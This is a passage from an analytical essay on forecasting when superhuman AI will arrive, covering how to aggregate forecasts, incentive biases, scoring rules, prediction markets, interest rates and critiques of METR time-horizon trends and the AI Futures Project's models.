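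Averaging log-odds works better when people think about a question in much the same way but have each seen slightly different, noisy evidence. Evidence multiplies odds, so it adds to log-odds, and averaging log-odds averages the strength of the evidence. The method suits small teams of careful forecasters who distinguish between 1% and 0.1%. It works badly for big surveys because a single answer of 0% makes the whole average zero, which is why Adamczewski couldn't use it on the AI researchers' answers.

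Neither method can give a result higher than the highest forecast or lower than the lowest. Suppose two people start at 10%, and each sees independent evidence that triples the odds, raising their forecast to 25%. Both methods give 25%, but someone who started at 10% and hears both forecasts should reach 50%. Organisers of forecasting tournaments sometimes correct for this by pushing the average further from 50%. In this example, that would lower the 25% when the evidence supports raising it. The correction should push the average further from where people started, and the more evidence the forecasters share, the smaller the push should be.

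The number of people who answer from each group shouldn't decide the result. If 100 people in one group say 40% and 10 people in another say 5%, averaging all 110 answers gives 37%. But if forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups, the two groups are worth only 3.3 and 2.7 independent forecasters. Weighting them that way gives 24%, close to the result of counting each group once. The group with the better record on AI could reasonably get more weight.

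## Do incentives distort the forecasts?

Many people who forecast superhuman AI stand to gain or lose from what others believe about it. This can change what they say in public and, over the years, what they think. To correct for a forecaster's incentives, a reader needs to know which way they bias the forecast and by how much.

### Who gains from saying "soon"?

Company leaders have the most money at stake. A company that might build superhuman AI in three years can sell its shares for more, and recruit talented engineers more easily, than one that sells a useful chatbot. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collects some of the boldest predictions, including those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Elon Musk, who called it 100% certain that AI would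 exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

The prospect of regulation gives AI company leaders mixed motives. Saying that superhuman AI is near may bring stricter rules, which a company would normally want to avoid. But a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or may use a short timeline to argue against rules, on the grounds that a foreign competitor would get there first.

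Some executives would rather their customers think AGI is far off. According to Gizmodo, Marc Benioff of Salesforce compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis. His doubts suit his company about as well as Amodei's optimism suits Anthropic, because businesses might hesitate to sign long contracts for Salesforce's software if they thought AI would soon make it unnecessary.

Organisations that work on AI safety depend on attention and donations, and a danger three years away attracts more of both than one 30 years away. But they also lose credibility when an early forecast proves wrong, which gives them some reason for caution. Academic sceptics mainly have their reputations at stake. A professor who has argued for 20 years that current methods can't produce general intelligence would have to disown much of her work to say otherwise. Predicting that superhuman AI won't arrive this year has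 also been safe, because that prediction has been right every year so far.

Companies that sell human forecasts have an interest in how well AI appears to forecast. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, and it objected when a Forecasting Research Institute blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group about AI beating them on the ForecastBench test. It pointed out that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, and that many questions were about weather, sport and share prices, where access to data helps AI. It also pointed out that the organisers tested several AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually win by luck.

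Anyone can check those points, so Good Judgment's commercial interest is no reason to dismiss them. The influence of that interest is easier to see in how the company presents its results. On one set of questions, superforecasters scored 0.40 and the nearest AI scored 0.59, with lower scores being better. Good Judgment described the superforecasters as almost 50% more accurate. The AI's score was almost 50% higher, but a company selling AI forecasts could have said that the humans' score was only about a third lower.

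### How much does a known bias take away?

Suppose a company leader would say "soon" with probability 0.95 if superhuman AI were near and 0.85 if it weren't. Hearing "soon" is then very weak evidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so a listener who gave near-term superhuman AI a 10% chance should raise her estimate only to about 11%. Hearing "not soon" would be much stronger evidence, because the ratio is 0.05/0.15, or one third, and her estimate should fall to under 4%.

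The same calculation works in reverse for someone who rarely says "soon":

| Speaker | Says "soon" if it is near | Says "soon" if it isn't | Listener at 10% hears "soon" | Listener at 10% hears "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 95% | 85% | 11% | 3.6% |
| Academic sceptic | 10% | 2% | 36% | 9% |
| Someone who ignores the evidence | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

Only the speaker in the last row provides no evidence. Dismissing company leaders entirely because of their commercial interests is therefore a mistake, and ignoring them is a bigger mistake on the rare occasions when their statements don't serve those interests.

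If ten company leaders all said that superhuman AI was coming soon, and their forecasts were independent, a listener's estimate of the chance that they were right would rise from 10% to 25%. But the leaders share a motive to say "soon", so the right estimate is probably much closer to 11%.

A constant bias does less damage. If a leader always names a date three years too early, a listener can add three years, just as she could adjust the forecasts of the meteorologist who said "two-thirds" too often.

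### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that would harm the speaker's interests if people believed it. For example, a company leader might tell investors that the next model has disappointed, or a safety organisation might tell donors that superhuman AI is further off than it thought. The AI Futures Project came close to making such a statement when it reported that events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*, its best-known work.

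A company leader who warns that AI could be catastrophic risks frightening customers and prompting regulation, but the warning also implies that the company's technology is extraordinarily powerful, which investors like to hear. Listeners usually don't know which effect the leader expected to be larger, so they can't tell whether the warning was against the leader's interest.

The superforecasters' forecast about ForecastBench is also a mixed case. They expected AI to beat them sooner than the experts did, which seems to go against their interests because they are known for their forecasting skill. But the survey published a median, so no individual lost clients over the forecast. Good Judgment also notes that many of those who gave an early date argued that the milestone would mean little.

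### Rewarding honest answers

Someone who wants honest forecasts can try to pay for them. The Brier score already favours honesty, and a little algebra shows that this holds for any belief. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what she reports. The second is zero when q = p and grows as q moves away from p. So if her payment falls in proportion to the score, she expects to earn the most by reporting her true belief.

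Prizes for the best few forecasters can reward exaggeration. Suppose 100 people enter a one-question contest and all believe the answer is 60% likely to be "yes". If 99 of them report 60% and one reports 100%, the exaggerator has, by their shared estimate, a 60% chance of winning outright. The other 99 get nothing if the answer is "yes" and split the prize if it is "no".

Even a perfect payment rule only rewards people for saying what they believe and for thinking about it carefully. If a company leader has sincerely convinced himself that superhuman AI will arrive in 2028, he will still forecast 2028 under that rule.

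Accuracy on distant questions is harder to motivate, because few people today will work for a reward that arrives in 2050. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) identifies a worse problem with events that would make the reward worthless. Suppose an employee has to estimate the chance that her firm will go bankrupt this quarter, and the firm will pay her for accuracy at the end of it. If the firm goes bankrupt, she gets nothing regardless of her estimate, so her best answer is zero, whatever she believes.

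Superhuman AI might have the same effect, by killing the forecaster or by making her so rich that the prize doesn't matter. Let w be the value she would place on a dollar if it arrived, as a fraction of the value she would place on it otherwise. Under the Brier score, her best report is then

pw / (pw + 1 − p)

If a forecaster believes the probability of superhuman AI is 50% and money would be worth half as much to her after it arrives, she should report 33%. If money would be worth nothing to her, she should report 0%.

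### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with good records into separate groups and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to another group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and answer accurately, her best guess about their answer is also her best guess about the truth.

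Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can discourage research. In one example, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. All three could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious research, and in each case nobody would gain by changing her answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the research, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, the others can win only by doing it too.

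Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group could win prizes by random draw. On a scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. The first two scores were statistically indistinguishable, though the accuracy group did slightly better when the researchers also scored the ranges people gave.

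This is good evidence that people try harder when they have to match experts. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting people they had reason to think were much better than themselves, so it isn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring. Two equally skilled groups might be less inclined to treat each other's forecasts as the truth, and skilled forecasters might be better at colluding. Karger and colleagues had two expert teams predict each other's forecasts of how 13 policies would affect Covid deaths. The teams largely agreed, but nobody could observe the right answers.

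Reciprocal scoring discourages people from using information that the other group lacks, which is a particular weakness when the subject is AI. Karger and colleagues propose to fix this with large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. But the most important facts about AI are often company secrets. If each outsider's chance of discovering one is 0.1%, there is a 95% chance that the whole team will miss it, and an insider who wants to be paid should forecast as though she didn't know it.

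The method also rewards agreement on a mistake as much as agreement on the truth. If both groups expect AI progress to slow because they have read the same essay, both will earn full marks. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still think combining the method with ordinary scoring would be valuable for catastrophic risks, even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. That range covers the near-term window for superhuman AI.

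A simpler approach has more evidence behind it. Lehmann reports that telling people honesty will maximise their reward, without explaining how, reliably makes their answers more accurate. In one experiment, people who had to hand over real money gave away 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. Those told that honesty would maximise their reward said 47%. But the promise may be false, and people who find that out may stop trusting the organisers. In another experiment, the promise worked only on women and inexperienced respondents, so it may have less effect on veteran forecasters.

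### A share of votes is not a probability

The LEAP panel borrowed the idea of predicting other people's judgements, and the result misled many readers. Its organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days. The organisers then asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario.

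The Forecasting Research Institute's report presented its respondents' forecast as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Gizmodo reported that experts gave the companies' timeline only a 23% chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, noticed that respondents had forecast a share of votes, not a probability. Bouchard compares it to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, even if the chance of an eruption is 49%.

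Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 10% would choose the rapid scenario even if it didn't. The share she should expect is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Her answer of 26% is close to her real probability, but someone who thought rapid progress was impossible and a quarter of the panel was gullible would give almost the same number. Readers can't tell from the published figure which of these views a forecaster holds.

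The blogger titotal took up the argument and persuaded the institute that this was an error. By early December 2025 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, had defended the design, saying that asking about the panel's later verdict made it possible to reward accurate answers. That is a real advantage, since nobody can measure "rapid progress" objectively. But the design makes the question harder to understand, and the institute's misreading suggests that some respondents probably misread it too. Also asking each expert for a plain probability would have solved most of the problem.

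### Bets and prediction markets

Bets discourage exaggeration by putting the forecaster's money at risk. Someone who stakes $100 to win $100 on superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2031 ought to believe it is at least 50% likely. But again, the winnings may be worth little if she is right. One solution is for a sceptic to give her $100 now, which she repays with $200, adjusted for inflation, if superhuman AI hasn't arrived by the deadline five years later. At a real interest rate of 3%, the $100 would grow to $116 by then, so she should expect to come out ahead if she thinks arrival is more than 42% likely. The sceptic has to trust her to repay.

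The size of the stake also matters. A public bet of $10,000 suggests that a graduate student believes the forecast, but an executive whose shares would gain millions from a confident prediction can treat the same bet as advertising.

Prediction markets attract more money and more people, but their prices can misstate the probability of an event that is years away. If a market pays no interest on the money it holds and bonds pay 5% a year, a dollar in five years is worth about 78 cents today, so a contract on an event with a 40% chance should cost about 31 cents. Prices for unlikely events can instead stay too high. If a contract costs 10 cents, a trader who is certain the event won't happen can pay 90 cents to bet against it and earn 11% over five years. Bonds would earn her 28%, so she has no reason to correct the price.

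The price falls further because money would be worth less to traders after superhuman AI. Before allowing for interest, the formula for the forecaster's best report also gives the price a trader would accept, so a trader who thinks superhuman AI is 50% likely can again end up paying only 33 cents.

Markets on what would happen under a particular policy can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses an example from Karger and colleagues. If governments impose mask rules mainly when many people are dying, forecasts of deaths will be higher with the rules than without them, even if masks save lives. Similarly, if governments would pause AI development only when superhuman AI looked imminent, a market might give superhuman AI a higher chance of arriving by 2031 with a pause than without one.

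### Do interest rates contain a forecast?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look for investors' forecasts in real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. They argue that these rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer or dead in ten years, so borrowers would have to offer more to persuade them to lend.

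A simplified calculation shows how high. Suppose that transformation, good or bad, would make a bond's repayment worth nothing to its owner. Let r₀ be the real interest rate that investors would require if they ignored AI, r the actual rate and T the number of years until repayment. The probability of transformation that investors have in mind is then

p = 1 − ((1 + r₀) / (1 + r))ᵀ

The real yield on ten-year American government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If investors would have required 2% without AI, this yield implies that they see an 8.5% chance of transformation within ten years. If they would have required 0%, the implied chance is 25%. If they would have required 2% and thought transformation 50% likely, the yield would be about 9.3%. Investors as a group evidently don't share the AI Futures Project's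 expectations, or don't think superhuman AI would change the value of money very much.

Real interest rates have risen, as short AI timelines would imply. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in 2023, they described 30- to 50-year real rates as low and concluded that either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly underestimating it. The 30-year real yield was 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). An August auction of 30-year TIPS reached 2.973%, the highest since the government resumed selling them in 2010 (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). Most of the rise in ten-year rates since February was in real rates, so higher expected inflation can't explain much of it (Chinn, *Is It Real?*, 2026).

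But the rise in bond yields may have more ordinary causes. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links it to heavy borrowing by both AI companies and governments. Borrowing by AI companies reflects optimism about AI, but a data centre can be profitable without superhuman AI. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. In early November, AI shares fell because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. Brooks argues that long-term rates should have fallen too if AI had been pushing them up, but they barely moved. One week is limited evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that hopes for AI are driving rates.

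Economists also disagree about how strongly interest rates should respond. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which people's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control, and finds that rates rise substantially beforehand. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on what AI produces. If AI mostly produced more of what people already have, an extra dollar would soon matter less to them, giving them less reason to save. If it produced a treatment that added 30 healthy years to their lives, they might save more to afford it, which would push rates down.

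Investors could also be wrong. Unlike people who answer surveys, they lose money when their forecasts are bad, but that incentive doesn't give them access to unreleased models or make them think about an event that no market has had to price. Someone who recognizes their mistake can bet against long-term bonds. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rose from 3% to 5%, the bond would lose 44% of its value, so she could profit well before superhuman AI arrived. But she needs other investors to change their minds while money is still useful to her, and she has to be able to absorb her losses until then.

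## Are trend lines and models more objective than judgement?

Most of the forecasts discussed so far come from people, who may be biased, badly informed or paid to sound confident. One alternative is to measure what AI can do, plot the results over time and extend the line until it reaches superhuman AI. METR's time horizon is the most popular measurement for this, and the AI Futures Project built its timeline models around it. But someone still has to choose which tasks to measure, what shape of line to draw and what level counts as superhuman, and the last two choices can change the forecast date by years.

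### How METR measures a time horizon

The measure dates from a study by Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and machine-learning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, its 50% horizon, METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer:

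odds of success = (H / t)ᵇ

Here t is the time a task takes a person, H is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which makes b roughly 1.15. On that curve, the model would complete a four-hour task about 14% of the time.

METR (2026) explains that a 50-minute horizon describes how much human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone, and that models usually finish much faster than people.

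Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows roughly tenfold each year.

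### Why it is getting harder to measure

Kinniment and colleagues warned in November 2026 that AI's research abilities were getting harder to measure, a problem that had been growing all year. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they are of little use for measuring a model with a horizon of a week. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Its estimate for the next version, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66.

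METR can add longer tasks, but timing a person on each one takes days or weeks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the organisation more often has to guess the human time for long tasks. The newest points on the chart therefore depend more on its staff's judgement than the older ones do.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the estimated growth from tenfold to 17-fold per year. METR (2026) considers the new set an improvement but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train their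 models to do, so a company could raise its model's horizon considerably by improving a few skills.

The trend is still more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Even that would shift a forecast by only about four months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The analysis couldn't rule out a more serious bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

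Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't necessarily raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length, so this unevenness affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

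### Do higher scores mean more useful work?

Benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that designers often build them to compare new models with old ones rather than with people. Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people.

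In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead on Epoch's work, averaging 65%. They were also close on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 164 for Fable and 166 for Astra. Their successors were nearly tied on the index in November, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, a 17-point difference that the index didn't show.

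Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November test met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These weaknesses matter more for a forecast of superhuman AI than a few points on an index do. But the tasks came from one small organisation, and its staff graded them by hand.

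Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and work is far larger. He uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside those companies. Converting index scores into METR's units gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes).

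These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and some real requests may be impossible for anyone to complete. If more than a fifth were impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 80% success and so would have no 80% horizon. Naam's data also leave out Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures.

If the gap were real and stayed at a factor of 133, it would amount to a delay of only about 25 months, because 133 is about seven doublings at METR's recent rate. Naam's more important claim is that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months of data from one company can't settle the matter, but another year of such data would be very informative.

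### What went into the AI 2027 model

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a quantitative forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming in AI research about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as people. The main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. The simpler of their two methods extended METR's trend, and these were its main inputs:

| Input | Value | Source |
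|---|---|---|
| Current 80% time horizon | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months | Judgement, based on METR's data |
| How much shorter each doubling is than the last | 10% | Judgement |
| Chance that doublings shorten like this | About 40–45% | Judgement |
| Horizon of a superhuman coder | 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) or 10 years (Lifland) | Judgement |
| How much AI already speeds up AI research | About 1.1 times | Judgement |

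Only the first number came directly from a measurement, and it had little effect on the result. The 10% mattered far more. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after that takes 10% less time, then n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total stays below 45 months however large n is, so on this curve the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The next table shows how long it would take to go from a 15-minute horizon to various longer ones, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out any further speed-up from AI doing research.

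| Horizon needed | Doublings | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years of work | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of 80 about what a superhuman coder requires. If the doubling time were constant, their dates would be more than two years apart. On the accelerating curve the difference is only eight months, and even a requirement of a million years adds just seven more months. A forecaster who accepts that curve will therefore get an early date almost regardless of the other inputs.

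### titotal's critique

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed the model and its code in 2025. One objection was that METR's data had only 11 points, which several curves fitted about equally well. Titotal found two such curves, each with three adjustable numbers. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

titotal then compared forecasts based on different assumptions, without endorsing any of them. Five of the six are below.

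| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerating curve, with research speeding up too | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues at a constant rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The slower trend since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth soon levels off | Never | Never |

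titotal also criticised how the forecasters had presented their work. A widely shared chart of AI's progress hadn't come from the model. The code for the second method used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, although the method appeared to depend on a curve fitted to scores on the RE-Bench machine-learning problems. titotal ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

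Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the chart misrepresented the model, dropped one argument for the accelerating curve and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He also said that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. titotal had wrongly said that the write-up left out the forecasters' chosen dates, and corrected this.

Lifland and titotal still disagreed about whether a model should include things nobody has measured. Lifland thought the chance of accelerating growth was too important to leave out. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, because there are fewer new skills to learn. titotal doubted this and wanted either evidence or a strong theoretical reason for a curve with such dramatic consequences.

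titotal was right that the accelerating curve had little support, but leaving it out wouldn't have made the forecast free of guesses. A constant doubling time is also an assumption about years that haven't happened yet. It is simpler and has described other technologies well, which makes it a sensible default, but METR's data can't show that it will hold.

Later measurements haven't settled the argument either, because both curves fit them. The horizon rose from 50 minutes to 40 hours, about 5.6 doublings, in roughly 20 months between early 2025 and autumn 2026. That increase would take about 20 months with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, or with one that starts at 4.5 months and shortens by 10% each time. But the next ten doublings would take 36 months at the constant rate and only 16 on the accelerating curve. Two forecasters could have been equally accurate so far and still disagree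 by more than a year and a half about when models will be able to do 20 years of work.

### The new model and its changing dates

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025. The new version forecasts the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its human programmers. It then estimates how quickly AI would take over the rest of AI research. These are the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for the Automated Coder:

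| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | A new treatment of how AI speeds up research |
| Early 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and better coding models |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |

The December model predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one had. The forecasters attributed more of this change to improvements in their modelling than to new evidence about AI.

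With Lifland's inputs, the new model gave late 2030. He added about a year and a half because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo's intuitive estimate was earlier than the model's, but he mostly went with the model.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast dates earlier, partly because METR's new measurements showed faster growth and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The cut was a reasonable response to seeing a better model, but it was his judgement and wasn't derived from METR's data.

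By August, Lifland and colleagues considered time horizons a seriously flawed basis for the forecast, partly because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. A simple version of the method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

months until the Automated Coder = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

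U is the current uplift, D is the number of months the extra speed takes to double, and A is the uplift at which an Automated Coder has arrived. Kokotajlo estimated U at 2, D at 5 and A at 20, so the Automated Coder would arrive 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028.

This is less of a measurement than it looks. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo chose 2 after also considering a researcher's private estimate. The formula would have given about May 2029 with METR's 1.2 and September 2027 with the staff's 4.

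The doubling time also came largely from opinions. Anthropic's staff had reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The forecasters adjusted this for an unusually strong model, which gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months, partly because two people he respected thought growth was slower. If the staff always overstate their extra speed by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. But if they became more enthusiastic during those seven months, part of the reported increase reflects their enthusiasm.

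The third method used revenue, which is easier to measure than the speed of a company's engineers, but someone still has to decide how much revenue would show that coding is fully automated. Time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the thresholds, since someone who already expects the Automated Coder in 2028 may find a threshold more plausible when it gives that date.

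### Should a forecaster know which way the next revision will go?

The forecast dates moved later, then earlier, and then earlier again in November 2026. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, so revisions alone don't prove that they are guessing, as critics sometimes claim. A forecaster is at fault if she could have predicted the direction of her revision.

Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 30% chance by the end of 2031. She thinks there is a 25% chance that next year's models will be astonishing, in which case she'll raise her estimate to 60%. Otherwise, she'll lower it to 20%. Her average future estimate is

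0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3

which is what she believes now. This has to be true of anyone whose probabilities are consistent. If she expected to give 50% on average next year, she would already have reason to give 50% today. Her expected revision is therefore zero, although she may be fairly sure that she will change her mind. In this example she will probably move down a little, but she might move up a lot.

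The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the median date is always between six and seven years away, so each year that passes without the event moves the median a year later. A forecaster who keeps postponing her date may therefore not be making a mistake.

Lifland applied the rule well to the original model. Its output was December 2028, but he gave 2030 because he suspected that it contained errors and that correcting them would push the date later. Cotra corrected her forecasts too little. In January 2026 she expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March METR had already measured one of about 12 hours. The "again" in her title is a sign that her revisions had become predictable.

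There is also a limit to how much a consistent forecaster should expect her estimates to swing. If she starts with probability p, and we square each change she makes until the answer is known and add up the squares, the expected total is

p × (1 − p)

Someone who starts at 30% should expect the squared changes in her forecast to total 0.21 by the time the answer is known. If she moves to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again, she has already reached 0.27, and the answer still isn't known. Doing this once could be bad luck, but someone who does it on question after question is overreacting to news.

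Lifland's revisions pass this test comfortably. In 2025, his median for the superhuman coder was 2030. His December figures imply about a 30% chance of the similar Automated Coder milestone by January 2030, and in August he gave 50%. If we treat the two milestones as one, his probability went from about 50% to 30% and back. The squares of those two changes add up to 0.08, while the expected total for someone starting at 50% is 0.25.

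A forecaster who revises in both directions isn't necessarily accurate. Someone who revised a forecast by tossing a coin would also move in both directions, and would pass the same test for bias if the changes were small enough. Three moves in a row towards earlier dates aren't much evidence of bias, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. Ten in a row would be a good reason to assume a date earlier than the forecaster's current one.

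### Is it better to write the guesses down?

A model's forecast may depend on the same guesses as a person's, but the model's guesses are easier to find and, unlike an intuition, can be changed to see how the forecast moves. titotal could identify the 10% in the *AI 2027* model and show how much depended on it. One Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the program's most likely date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

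Writing a model can also change its makers' minds. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date later, largely because of the modelling, which is some evidence that he wasn't just adjusting the inputs to get the answer he wanted. Lifland admitted that he had probably adjusted inputs this way to some extent without meaning to. Someone who chooses six inputs by feel can easily reject combinations that give a date she finds absurd, and the final date will then look like independent support for what she already thought.

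Adding detail to a model makes its reliance on judgement harder to notice. The extra parts can include more of what matters, but each may need another guess, and few readers will check them all. A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, according to the METR progress report. Simple versions help show how much the forecast date depends on a few assumptions, even if the full model is more realistic.

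The AI Futures Project thinks extending measured trends has probably worked better in the past than intuition alone, and the results of the simple trend rule in the 2022 forecasting tournament support this. The evidence is strongest for short extensions of a single measurement, such as next year's time horizon. It is much weaker on whether a one-year horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, and on how long it would then take to reach superhuman AI. For those steps, the model's date is about as trustworthy as the people who chose its inputs.

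## What is an insider's judgement worth when the evidence is secret?

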